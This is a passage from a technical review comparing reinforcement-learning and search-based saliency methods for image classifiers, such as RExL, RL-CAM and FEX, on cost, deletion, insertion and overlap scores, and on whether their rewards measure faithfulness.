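2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination that needs it. If the dog's face spans the two left rectangles and the classifier needs both, each gets 1/2.
3. Split the rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination again, and repeat until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels.
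4. Do all this from 20 random starting splits and average the results into a map.
5. Reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original answer returns.

The number of queries ReX makes grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels. ReX also needs less access to the network than the reinforcement learning methods, because it only checks whether the top answer stays the same and doesn't use probabilities. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, its explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average.

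*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) borrows delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. DD-CAM looks for a small set of the classifier's internal feature maps that is enough to preserve the classifier's answer. Suppose there are eight feature maps, and the answer depends on numbers 2 and 4. Switching off 5 to 8 doesn't change the answer, so the algorithm discards all four at once. Switching off 1 and 2 together changes the answer, and so does switching off 3 and 4, so the algorithm tests single maps and discards 1, then 3. It stops at 2 and 4 because removing either would change the answer.

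The final set is minimal in that no single feature map can be removed, although a smaller set may exist. DD-CAM then adds up the selected feature maps, weighting each by how much the class score drops without it. It uses no gradients, but it has to read and switch off the classifier's internal units, so black-box access isn't enough.

### Seconds per image

The table gives the published running times, alongside those of RISE and Grad-CAM from the same test where available. The studies used different hardware and classifiers, so only times in the same row can be safely compared.

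| Method | Seconds per image | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RExL | 1.5–1.9 | 8.4–20.4 | – |
| FEX | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.015 |
| ReX | 4–6 | 10 | near 0 |
| DD-CAM | 1.5–1.9 | – | 0.01–0.04 |
| Connected regions (Halmazňa) | 50 | – | 0.24 (Grad-CAM++) |
| McXai | 300 | – | – |

Agarwal and colleagues averaged RExL's times over 100 images. They also timed extremal perturbation, which optimises a mask of fixed area for each image, and found that it took 14 to 19 seconds. They didn't time Grad-CAM but concede that it is much faster than their method.

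RExL was only about six times faster than RISE on ResNet-50, even though it uses about 160 times fewer queries. It explains an image with about 50, compared with the 8,000 that Petsiuk and colleagues recommend for RISE on that classifier. The speedup is probably smaller because RISE can draw all its masks in advance and run them through the classifier in large batches. RExL has to wait for each result before choosing the next block, and it also runs the agent's own ResNet-50 at every step.

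FEX avoids this problem because it draws the whole map in one pass. Pan and colleagues report that FEX took 7.0 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 14.9 for Grad-CAM and 260.2 for RISE. FEX can be faster than Grad-CAM because it needs no backward pass. RISE's time depends on the number of masks, which Pan and colleagues limited to 100 per image. With its usual 4,000 to 8,000 masks, RISE would take roughly three to six hours for the same images, though its maps would presumably be better.

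This speed comes from amortisation, which spreads the computation of one training run over many images and doesn't require reinforcement learning. FastSHAP, an earlier method, also explains an image in one pass, using a network trained to predict SHAP values. Reinforcement learning lets FEX train without imitating another method's explanations. Pan and colleagues argue that such imitation would limit the quality of FEX's explanations.

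Besides speed, a trained agent offers consistency. Halmazňa ran two randomised searches ten times on each of 30 photographs. The regions scored almost equally well each time, but the overlap figures imply that two runs typically shared only about ten of their 15 segments, so repeating a search could give a noticeably different explanation. FEX's network returns the same map every time, and RExL's order varies only with the noise.

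### What the training costs

Training RExL's dataset-specific agent takes 10 million steps, each of which uses one query. According to Agarwal and colleagues, RISE uses around 5,000 masks per image, so 10 million queries would be enough to explain 2,000 images with RISE. For fewer images than that, RISE would use fewer queries than training the agent.

Class-specific agents take more steps to train. The 20 agents for VOC 2007 took 40 million steps in all, enough queries to run RISE on 8,000 images. Agents for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 2 billion steps. Each RISE query also returns the probabilities of every class, so a single set of masks gives a map for each class. RExL has to start hiding the image afresh for each one.

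Queries can also cost money. Suppose an online service charges a dollar per thousand images. Training RExL's dataset-specific agent would cost $10,000, and each explanation after that would cost 5 cents. RISE, which needs no training, would cost $5 per image. If the service updated its classifier, RExL's agent might need retraining.

FEX trains for about five hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor. With 1.3 million photographs and five masks for each, it queries the classifier at least 6.5 million times. If the timing tests ran on similar hardware, FEX would save as much time as its training took after about 1,700 images compared with RISE at 4,000 masks, about 71,000 compared with RISE at 100 masks, and more than 2 million compared with Grad-CAM, which needs no training. Speed is therefore a weak reason to train FEX for someone who can use the classifier's gradients.

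RL-CAM has a trained agent but still searches every image. Its papers don't give the total number of queries per map, but it can be estimated from their description. A mask covering a quarter of the image contains 3,136 of the 12,544 patches. At eight patches per step, the search takes at least 392 steps, each with a full round of probing, or about 4.9 million queries. One map therefore takes almost half as many queries as RExL's whole training run.

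A smaller region would take fewer queries. If only 100 patches needed noise, 13 steps might be enough, but they would still require about 163,000 queries, 20 times as many as RISE uses with 8,000 masks. The RL-CAM team's earlier attack has a reported average of 169 queries, which is too few for even one full round of this probing, so that figure must either leave out the probes or come from a version with far fewer patches.

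### The missing comparison with greedy search

The simplest alternative to RExL's agent is greedy search on the same grid. Try hiding each of the 49 blocks, keep the one that lowers the class probability most, then try the remaining 48, and so on. Hiding the entire image this way takes at most

$$49 + 48 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}225$$

queries. This is about 25 times what the trained agent needs, but well below RISE's total, and it requires no training at all. It might not even be slower than the agent, because all the trials within a step can run as one batch. At the speed per query implied by RISE's time on ResNet-50, 1,225 queries would take roughly 1.4 to 2.2 seconds, about the same as RExL. Smaller batches would probably add a little to this estimate.

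Agarwal and colleagues didn't compare their agent with greedy search, and the RL-CAM paper doesn't make this comparison for its maps either, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. An agent should beat greedy search only where planning helps, as with the dog's two redundant eyes. If photographs rarely contain this kind of redundancy, the agent has little to gain from planning.

Halmazňa's thesis gives some idea of how much planning could help, although it searches for connected regions and doesn't train an agent. These are the average drops in class probability on 100 ImageNet photographs, with the search time in brackets:

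| Strategy | 30 segments | 90 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.45 (0.7 s) | 0.63 (2.5 s) |
| Looking two or three segments ahead | 0.53 (39 s) | 0.68 (82 s) |
| Monte Carlo graph search | 0.51 (26 s) | 0.57 (111 s) |

Looking ahead improved on greedy search by 0.08 for the smaller regions and 0.05 for the larger ones, but it took more than 30 times as long. The most elaborate strategy did worse than greedy search on the larger regions. A trained agent would have an advantage over both greedy search and looking ahead if it could match the results of looking ahead in one or two seconds.

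Testing this would take little compute. Researchers could run greedy search with RExL's grid, noise and classifiers, turn its order and the agent's into maps in the same way, and compare the deletion scores. At 1,225 queries per image, 1,000 photographs would take about 1.2 million queries, an eighth of the number used to train the dataset-specific agent. If the scores were equal, training would save queries on later images without making the maps better.

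## How do the learned maps compare with gradient-based maps?

The learned maps beat gradient-based maps on some published tests and lose on others. RExL has better deletion scores than Grad-CAM for ResNet-50 but worse ones for VGG16, and its insertion scores are worse for both. RL-CAM reports much better overlap between its maps and outlined objects, but its two results tables contradict each other. FEX slightly outperforms a strong gradient-based method, but on a vision transformer, not a convolutional network.

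All these figures come from the methods' own developers. The teams also chose different scores, so the figures can't show which of the three methods is best.

### RExL does better on deletion than on insertion

Agarwal and colleagues tested RExL on ImageNet, VOC 2007 and COCO 2014, whose everyday scenes often contain several objects. They compared it with Grad-CAM, NormGrad, RISE and extremal perturbation. Grad-CAM and NormGrad both combine a layer's activations with gradients. Extremal perturbation finds its mask by gradient descent, which requires sending gradients back through the classifier, although the RExL paper classes it as a black-box method. RISE is therefore the only one of the four that uses only queries to the classifier.

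These are the deletion scores, where lower is better. The RExL column is for the dataset-specific agent.

| Images and classifier | Grad-CAM | NormGrad | RISE | Extremal perturbation | RExL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.275 | 0.285 | 0.275 | 0.355 | 0.342 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.310 | 0.349 | 0.290 | 0.357 | 0.243 |
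| COCO, VGG16 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.292 | 0.284 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.261 | 0.303 | 0.227 | 0.299 | 0.200 |

And these are the insertion scores, where higher is better:

| Images and classifier | Grad-CAM | NormGrad | RISE | Extremal perturbation | RExL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.615 | 0.517 | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.464 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.677 | 0.455 | 0.727 | 0.690 | 0.529 |
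| VOC, VGG16 | 0.850 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.871 | 0.755 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.755 |
| COCO, VGG16 | 0.713 | 0.640 | 0.631 | 0.718 | 0.592 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.740 | 0.690 | 0.701 | 0.750 | 0.678 |

With ResNet-50, the RExL agent has the best deletion score on VOC and COCO and the second best on ImageNet, behind RISE. With VGG16, its deletion score is the worst of the five methods on ImageNet and fourth on VOC and COCO. Its insertion score is the lowest in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, and in the sixth only NormGrad does worse.

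The agent is trained to get low deletion scores, so the first table favors it. Schinagl and colleagues combine the two metrics by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Grad-CAM beats the RExL agent on this combined score in every row. With ResNet-50, the gap is large on ImageNet (0.554 against 0.407) and almost zero on COCO (0.479 against 0.478).

The class-specific agents do better. On VOC with ResNet-50, the difference between their two scores is 0.561, ahead of Grad-CAM's 0.540, and they have the best deletion score of all the methods on 15 of the 20 classes. With VGG16, Grad-CAM stays ahead on both scores, and the agents lead on only 5 classes.

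On ImageNet, the ten class-specific agents average 0.111 on deletion with ResNet-50 and 0.139 with VGG16. RISE, the next-best method, averages 0.149 with both. These numbers aren't comparable with the ImageNet rows above, because the ten classes are the ones the classifiers recognise best. When a classifier is confident, its probability starts higher and takes more deletions to bring down, which probably raises every method's score.

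RExL does worse with VGG16, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because a weaker classifier may not always reward the right choice of region. But the reward and the deletion score both come from the same network's probabilities, so a choice that confuses VGG16 should get a good reward and a good score, whether or not it looks sensible. Grad-CAM's deletion scores are also better for VGG16 than for ResNet-50 on all three collections. Another possible cause is that the agent always processes the picture with a ResNet-50, whose features may be less useful for predicting what will confuse a VGG16. Training an agent on VGG16 features would test this.

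The comparison seems fair to the other methods. RISE ran with its recommended settings, and the ImageNet scores for RISE and Grad-CAM agree to three decimal places with those Petsiuk and colleagues published. Extremal perturbation may have been at a disadvantage because its mask always covered 12% of the image, whatever the size of the object.

RExL had an advantage of its own, because Agarwal and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ after it gave the best deletion scores on the same VOC test photographs they used for the comparison. The advantage was small, since the agent would still have had the best deletion score for ResNet-50 at $\lambda = 0.7$ or $0.8$. At $\lambda = 0$, its scores are almost identical to RISE's.

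The RExL tables use only one replacement for the removed pixels for each score, and a different replacement might have changed the order of the methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings by deletion and insertion are highly sensitive to this choice.

### RL-CAM reports a large lead in object overlap

Sarkar and colleagues measured how well each map overlaps the object in the photograph. They tested the maps on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, and trained the agent on other photographs. RL-CAM's map is already a region, but the other methods produce graded maps, so the researchers converted each graded map to a region by keeping every pixel above 40% of the map's highest value.

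They used two measures of overlap. If $A$ is the region that the map marks and $B$ is the outlined object, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose the outlined dog covers 100 patches, the map marks 100 patches, and 50 patches are in both. Dice is (2 × 50) / (100 + 100) = 0.50. The two regions together cover 150 patches, so IoU is 50 / 150 = 0.33. Both measures run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions.

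Each cell gives the average Dice first and the average IoU second:

| Classifier | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | Ablation-CAM | RL-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.24 | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| VGG-16 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.58 / 0.69 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.18 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.73 |
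| Average | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.59 / 0.68 |

RL-CAM scores best in every row. The paper reports Dice gains of about 22% for ResNet-50, 29% for VGG-16 and 22% for Inception-v3, all of which are differences in percentage points. The first two gains are over the next-best method, but the Inception-v3 gain is over Ablation-CAM. Eigen-CAM did better than Ablation-CAM on that classifier, and RL-CAM's gain over it is 19 points.

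Of the four rival methods, only Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ use gradients. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights it by how much the class score changes. Eigen-CAM uses principal component analysis to show the main pattern that the feature maps share. It needs neither gradients nor class scores (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020, *Eigen-CAM*), so its map is the same for "pomeranian" and "tennis ball". *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that this map doesn't reflect what contributed to the prediction.

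RL-CAM is the only gradient-free method in this test that works with black-box access, because the other two need the classifier's feature maps. Eigen-CAM ignores the class but has a higher average Dice than Grad-CAM, so a method can do well on this test by finding the main object, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

### Why the two RL-CAM tables can't both be right

Write $J$ for the IoU on one photograph. The sizes of the two regions add up to their union plus their overlap, because the sum counts the overlap twice. Putting this into the Dice formula and dividing top and bottom by the union gives

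$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B| + |A \cap B|} = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

Since $J$ is at most 1, the denominator is at most 2, so Dice is at least as high as the IoU, $J$, on every photograph. The two are equal only at 0 and 1. The average Dice therefore can't be lower than the average IoU over the same photographs.

In the RL-CAM results, the average IoU is higher than the average Dice in 11 of the 15 combinations of method and classifier. For RL-CAM on VGG-16, the average IoU is 0.69 and the average Dice is 0.58. The paper uses the standard definitions, under which IoU can't exceed Dice, so at least one of the tables must be wrong.

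The Dice and IoU scores are also inconsistent in a figure of a single hummingbird, where no averaging is involved. RL-CAM's map has a Dice of 0.57, which corresponds to an IoU of 0.40, but the printed IoU is 0.60. Eigen-CAM's Dice of 0.23 corresponds to an IoU of 0.13, but the printed IoU is 0.31.

Swapping the labels of the two tables wouldn't fix them, because the other four combinations would then be impossible. For example, Ablation-CAM on Inception-v3 would have a Dice of 0.29 and an IoU of 0.37.

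The printed IoU may instead be the average of the IoU for the object and the IoU for the background, a common measure in image segmentation. The numbers for the hummingbird would then be possible, for instance if the bird filled a fifth of the picture. This is only a guess, and such a measure would give relatively high scores to maps that mark very little. With an object that size, an empty map would score 0 for the object and 0.80 for the background, and the average of 0.40 is higher than any rival method's average in the table.

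### What is left of RL-CAM's lead

RL-CAM has the highest score for every classifier in both tables. If either table is right, its regions matched the outlines better than the rivals' regions did. But the size of the lead is uncertain:

| | RL-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average IoU, if the Dice table is right | 0.42–0.59 | 0.11–0.20 |
| Average Dice, if the IoU table is right | 0.68–0.81 | 0.22–0.36 |

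These are ranges because an average Dice doesn't determine the average IoU. With an average Dice of 0.59, the average IoU could be as low as 0.42, if every photograph had the same Dice, or as high as 0.59, if 59% of the maps were perfect and the rest missed completely. The competing methods' numbers contain the same error as RL-CAM's, so it is probably in the scoring code and could have affected both tables.

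Grad-CAM's average Dice of 0.20 is also suspiciously low. A map that marks the whole photograph has an IoU equal to the share of the frame that the object fills, so its Dice is above 0.20 whenever the object fills more than a ninth of the frame. Most objects in ImageNet photographs probably do, so Grad-CAM may well have scored lower in this test than a map that marks everything.

The 40% threshold could be partly responsible. Sarkar and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that gave the best results, but they used it for every activation map. Suppose two methods rank the pixels of the dog photograph identically, with values from 0 to 1, but the second method's values are the squares of the first's. The 40% threshold then keeps pixels with first-method values above 0.40 for the first method, but only those with first-method values above 0.63 for the second. The regions can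 differ a lot despite the identical rankings. It would be fairer to choose a threshold for each method on separate photographs, or to use a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold.

Anyone reproducing the comparison would also need to determine which photographs to include. RL-CAM has no map for a photograph that the classifier already gets wrong, and the paper doesn't specify whether the 1,000 photographs include any.

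### FEX draws level with a gradient method built for transformers

Pan and colleagues compared FEX with other methods using the same accuracy areas as in their ablations. An area of 0.322 means the classifier was right 32% of the time, averaged over the whole process of hiding patches. They also measured the mean IoU between the patches with above-average values and the outlined objects in 4,276 photographs.

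| Method | Uses the classifier's gradients | Most important first (lower is better) | Least important first (higher is better) | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million photographs | No | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.659 |
| FEX, 50,000 photographs | No | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.469 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 photographs | No | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.481 |
| RISE, 100 masks | No | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.302 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 0.428 | 0.722 | 0.371 |
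| GradSHAP | Yes | 0.460 | 0.707 | 0.496 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.554 | 0.555 | 0.446 |
| AttLRP | Yes | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.652 |
| Random ranking | – | 0.635 | 0.579 | 0.324 |

Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP average the pixel gradient over altered copies of the photograph. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) presents AttLRP, a method designed for transformers. AttLRP works backwards from the class score, dividing it among the parts of each layer that contributed to it. In each layer, it multiplies these shares by the gradients of the attention weights and keeps only the positive results. It then multiplies the results from all the layers together to find how much each patch contributed to the score.

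FEX with the full training set is the best method in all three columns. It clearly beats AttLRP when the most important patches are removed first, lowering the classifier's average accuracy by 4.3 points more. Its lead in mean IoU is only 0.007, and the two are nearly tied on pixel accuracy, another measure of overlap, at 0.817 and 0.816. Pan and colleagues averaged FEX over three trained explainers but don't report how much they varied, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. Still, FEX only needs to query the classifier, while AttLRP needs its weights, activations and gradients, so matching AttLRP is a good result, and the most convincing one among the three methods.

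FEX needs a lot of training photographs to reach these results. When trained on 50,000, it does worse than AttLRP on every test except the one that hides the most important patches first.

FastSHAP had less training data than the full FEX because Pan and colleagues found it too slow to train on all of ImageNet. When both are trained on 50,000 photographs, FEX is better when the most important patches are removed first, and FastSHAP is better in the other two columns. FastSHAP might also have done better with a different explainer. Its explainer here was a U-Net, whereas *FastSHAP* (2021) used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, and FEX's explainer also started from a trained network.

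The comparison is unfair to RISE, which used only 100 masks per photograph and had a lower mean IoU than a random ranking. Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so 8,000 masks would reduce it to about a ninth of its level at 100. Pan and colleagues also limited Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP to 100 queries. This is a reasonable way to compare methods when computation is limited, but it doesn't show how good RISE's maps can be.

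The random ranking should give about the same area whichever end the hiding starts from, because a random order is still random when reversed. But the two areas are 0.635 and 0.579, a gap much too large to be chance with 5,000 photographs. Something other than the order must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the way the random maps were made. It is therefore unsafe to compare areas across the two columns, though comparing methods within a column is probably safe.

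### Grad-CAM is a weak opponent on a transformer

FEX's largest win is over Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so using Grad-CAM on one requires a substitute for them, and Pan and colleagues chose the last hidden state.

This is a risky choice. A standard vision transformer processes an extra item, the class token, alongside the patches, and its final layer uses only that token. If Grad-CAM uses the transformer's last output, the gradients are therefore zero for every patch, as *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* points out. That paper instead applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer, where the area was 0.341 with the most important pixels hidden first and 0.415 with the least important hidden first, so the ranking contained some information. In the FEX test, the two areas are almost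 identical.

Pan and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps can't have been blank, because they overlap the objects better than random maps do. Their software may have averaged the gradients over all the tokens, including the class token, which would give usable weights.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible versions of the method for a single standard transformer, differing in the layer, kind of feature and gradients they use. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps covered the dog, others were almost inverted, and some from the last layer were nearly blank. Intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps than the final one. The researchers also examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to transformers, and 101 of them cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

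Schinagl and colleagues tested eight existing methods on a vision transformer, and Grad-CAM had the worst deletion and insertion scores. Outperforming Grad-CAM on a transformer therefore shows little about gradient-based maps in general, and the comparison with AttLRP is much more informative.

### A recent test on a convolutional network

On a convolutional network, Grad-CAM is still hard to beat with gradient-free activation maps. Schinagl and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, on all 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. They replaced hidden pixels with black, grey or blur and averaged the scores over all three.

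| Method | Uses the classifier's gradients | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | No | 0.378 | 0.543 | 0.821 |
| Ablation-CAM | No | 0.334 | 0.589 | 0.742 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | 0.316 | 0.601 | 0.019 |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | 0.275 | 0.627 | 0.004 |
| Their trained explainer | In training only | 0.174 | 0.591 | 0.005 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do worse than Grad-CAM on both scores and take about 200 times as long, so avoiding gradients is not an advantage in itself. In the RL-CAM test, Ablation-CAM beat Grad-CAM on average, so the ranking of these methods depends on whether the test measures object overlap or the classifier's response.

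Schinagl and colleagues' trained explainer has a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM but a worse insertion score, even though its training gave deletion and insertion equal weight. Three additional training steps on each test photograph raised its insertion score to 0.608, still below Grad-CAM's 0.627. RExL has the same pattern with ResNet-50, though its agent was trained only on deletion.

The explainer's lead over Grad-CAM on deletion is 0.10, while RExL's lead on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is only 0.001. The classifiers and the replacements differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a trained explainer can gain much more on deletion than RExL does. RExL might fall short because its agent can't use the classifier's gradients in training, or because its 7 by 7 grid is too coarse. Schinagl and colleagues varied their grid from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 during training. Training their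 explainer on a fixed 7 by 7 grid and testing it alongside RExL would separate the two causes.

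## Does a high reward mean that the map is faithful?

A high reward doesn't guarantee a faithful map. It shows that the agent changed the classifier's output in the rewarded way, but an agent can sometimes do that without finding the evidence the classifier used for its original answer. The table lists the question behind each reward and one way an agent can score well with a poor map.

| Method | What earns a high reward | Question about the classifier | How a poor map could still score well |
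|---|---|---|---|
| RExL | Low class probability after each removal | Which blocks, covered with noise, bring the probability down fastest? | Scatter the noise so that the picture looks like no photograph at all |
| RL-CAM | Probability moved away from the true class, per unit of distortion | Where does slight noise push the classifier towards a mistake most cheaply? | Mark sensitive patches that contributed nothing to the answer |
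| FEX | Class probability per visible patch | Which few patches produce the answer alone? | Show one of several equally good regions and leave out the rest |
| McXai, first game | A right answer turned wrong in few moves | Which few features, once hidden, overturn the answer? | Hide features with a colour that suggests another class |
| McXai, second game | A wrong answer turned right in few moves | Which few features misled the classifier? | Hide features with a colour that suggests the right class |

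Nobody can reward faithfulness directly, so every reward is a proxy for it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that estimates of importance are only needed because the true importance of each input is unknown.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

The rewards fall into two groups, based on two definitions from Dabkowski and Gal. Here, a region is "necessary" if the network no longer gives its answer when the region is removed, and "sufficient" if the region alone produces that answer. RExL, McXai's first game and, roughly, RL-CAM reward finding necessary regions, while FEX rewards finding sufficient ones.

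One photograph can contain several regions that are each sufficient for a classifier's prediction. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) searched for such regions on a 7 by 7 grid, the same size as RExL's. It counted a set of blocks as sufficient if those blocks alone gave the class at least 90% of its original probability and no smaller part of the set did. In one photograph of a goldfinch, the classifier confidently predicted "goldfinch" from each of three different regions.

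They ran the search on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG classifier. About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten blocks (a fifth of the picture) or fewer. Two tables in the paper conflict on how many photographs had more than one sufficient region. For the widest search, one table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per photograph, with two the most common count, but the other shows only one region for 79% of photographs. Even in the second table, 18% have at least two.

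RExL's agent would have to damage all three regions to change the classifier's answer for the goldfinch, while FEX's agent could earn a high reward by showing just one. Each map would be correct for its own agent's task. But someone who saw only FEX's region might wrongly conclude that covering it would change the answer.

### Why training on deletion leaves insertion weak

The same distinction helps explain why RExL, which trains only on removal, has poor insertion scores. In the dog-breed example from Agarwal and colleagues, the classifier needs part of the face to tell the breeds apart, but that part alone isn't enough.

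Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, 100 of which are dog breeds. A dog's body adds 8 to the score of every breed, a detail of the face adds 6 only to the score of "pomeranian", and all other scores are 0. The softmax then gives "pomeranian" a probability of 0.80 for the whole dog, 0.01 without the detail, and 0.29 for the detail alone, so the detail is necessary for a high probability but not sufficient.

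Now put the detail and the body in separate blocks, add two blocks of sky and grass, and compare two orders:

| Order | Hiding one by one | Average | Revealing one by one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail, body, sky, grass | 0.010, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.29, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Detail, sky, grass, body | 0.010, 0.010, 0.010, 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.29, 0.80 | 0.42 |

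The orders differ by 0.005 on deletion and by 0.25 on insertion. Once the agent has hidden the detail, it can gain almost no more reward, so it hardly learns to rank the dog's body above the sky. The random noise in the blocks could easily obscure such a small difference in return.

If this is right, insertion scores should drop most when many classes look alike, as Agarwal and colleagues also argue. RExL's insertion score is about 0.15 lower than Grad-CAM's on ImageNet and about 0.10 lower on VOC, whose 20 classes are quite distinct. These gaps fit the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

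### Training on a score and reporting it as evidence

RExL's return is a deletion score, so a good deletion score on new photographs shows that the training worked and that the policy generalises. It can't show that the deletion score measures faithfulness, because a flaw in the score would improve both the training and test results.

The problem also exists outside image classification. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares explanation methods for language models, including Value Zeroing, which sets features to zero and measures the effect on the prediction. When deletion and insertion are based on the change in prediction probability, Value Zeroing should in theory be unbeatable, because it measures the same effect. The paper instead counts how often the model's answer flips, and notes that this may weaken the advantage.

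Schinagl and colleagues, who trained their explainer on deletion and insertion, also tested it on measures outside its training. One is the average drop. It multiplies the photograph by the map, with values scaled from 0 to 1, and records how far the class probability falls as a percentage. Lower is better, because a good map should keep the evidence visible. These are results for a vision transformer:

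| Method | Optimised for deletion and insertion | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their explainer | Yes | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| MDA | Yes | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| TIS | No | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| ViT-CX | No | 0.175 | 0.571 | 12.5% |

MDA searches each photograph for the order of patches that gives the best evaluation scores. Among nine methods, including a version of the paper's explainer without its extra training steps, MDA came third on deletion and eighth on the average drop. The full explainer came first on deletion and third on the average drop.

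The average drop is also flawed, because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the photograph unchanged and gets a perfect 0%. It therefore favours maps with high values over large areas, and MDA's poor result may partly reflect how MDA scales its values. Still, the table shows that doing well on the optimised scores doesn't guarantee doing well on another measure. Schinagl and colleagues report that further tests confirm their explainer's advantage, but they still describe deletion and insertion as proxies for explanation quality.

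### Is a stated objective more honest than a heuristic?

One defence of these methods is that they have an explicit objective. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, criticise gradient-based methods for not optimising an objective that would ensure accurate explanations. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) treats an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to certain inputs. Faithfulness is then the accuracy of those predictions, which can be measured.

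The defence is partly right. RExL's map implies that covering the red blocks with noise will quickly lower the probability, and we can test whether it does. Grad-CAM's formula implies no such prediction, so it is harder to say when a Grad-CAM map is wrong.

But people usually take a saliency map to mean, more broadly, that the classifier relied on the highlighted parts. If it did, the probability should also fall when someone covers the red blocks in black, blurs them or pastes part of another photograph over them. An explainer trained on one kind of alteration has to pass this test on other kinds before success on its stated objective supports the broader claim.

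Stating an objective also doesn't make the score for that objective better evidence. Grad-CAM wasn't trained on deletion or insertion, so both scores are independent tests of its maps. For RExL, only insertion is close to an independent test, and RExL does worst on it.

Shitole and colleagues asked people to make predictions of this kind. They showed participants two versions of a photograph, each with different parts covered, and asked which one the classifier would score higher. Participants who saw a diagram showing several sufficient regions and how removing blocks from them lowered the probability answered correctly significantly more often than those who saw ordinary saliency maps. An explanation can therefore leave out a lot of what people need to make such predictions, even if everything it shows is true.

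### When the altered picture looks strange

A photograph with blocks of noise in it is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. The probability of "pomeranian" might fall because the noise hid the dog's face, or because the whole picture now looks odd.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it.

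Some orders of removal probably make the picture stranger than others, which could affect the saliency map. Eight noisy blocks in a 2 by 4 rectangle have 12 block-lengths of edge against the rest of the picture, while eight scattered ones can have 32. If those artificial edges confuse the classifier, RExL's agent can increase its return by scattering its choices. Agarwal and colleagues mention in an appendix that they gave the noise the same average colour as the photographs, but this doesn't remove the edges. Comparing scattered and compact sets of background blocks would show how large the effect is.

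A replacement can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal describe a green patch that the classifier treats as grass, which makes "giraffe" more probable. They also show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost invisibly but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. Fine-grained masks are the most prone to this, so RExL's large blocks offer some protection.

### The replacement changes the winner

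Even with a very simple classifier, the best order for replacing pixels can depend on what replaces them, so two different orders can both be right. Suppose the score is twice the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B, and the two pixels have brightness 0.6 and 1.0. Painting A black lowers the score by 1.2 and painting B black lowers it by 1.0, so A should go first. With mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, so B should go first.

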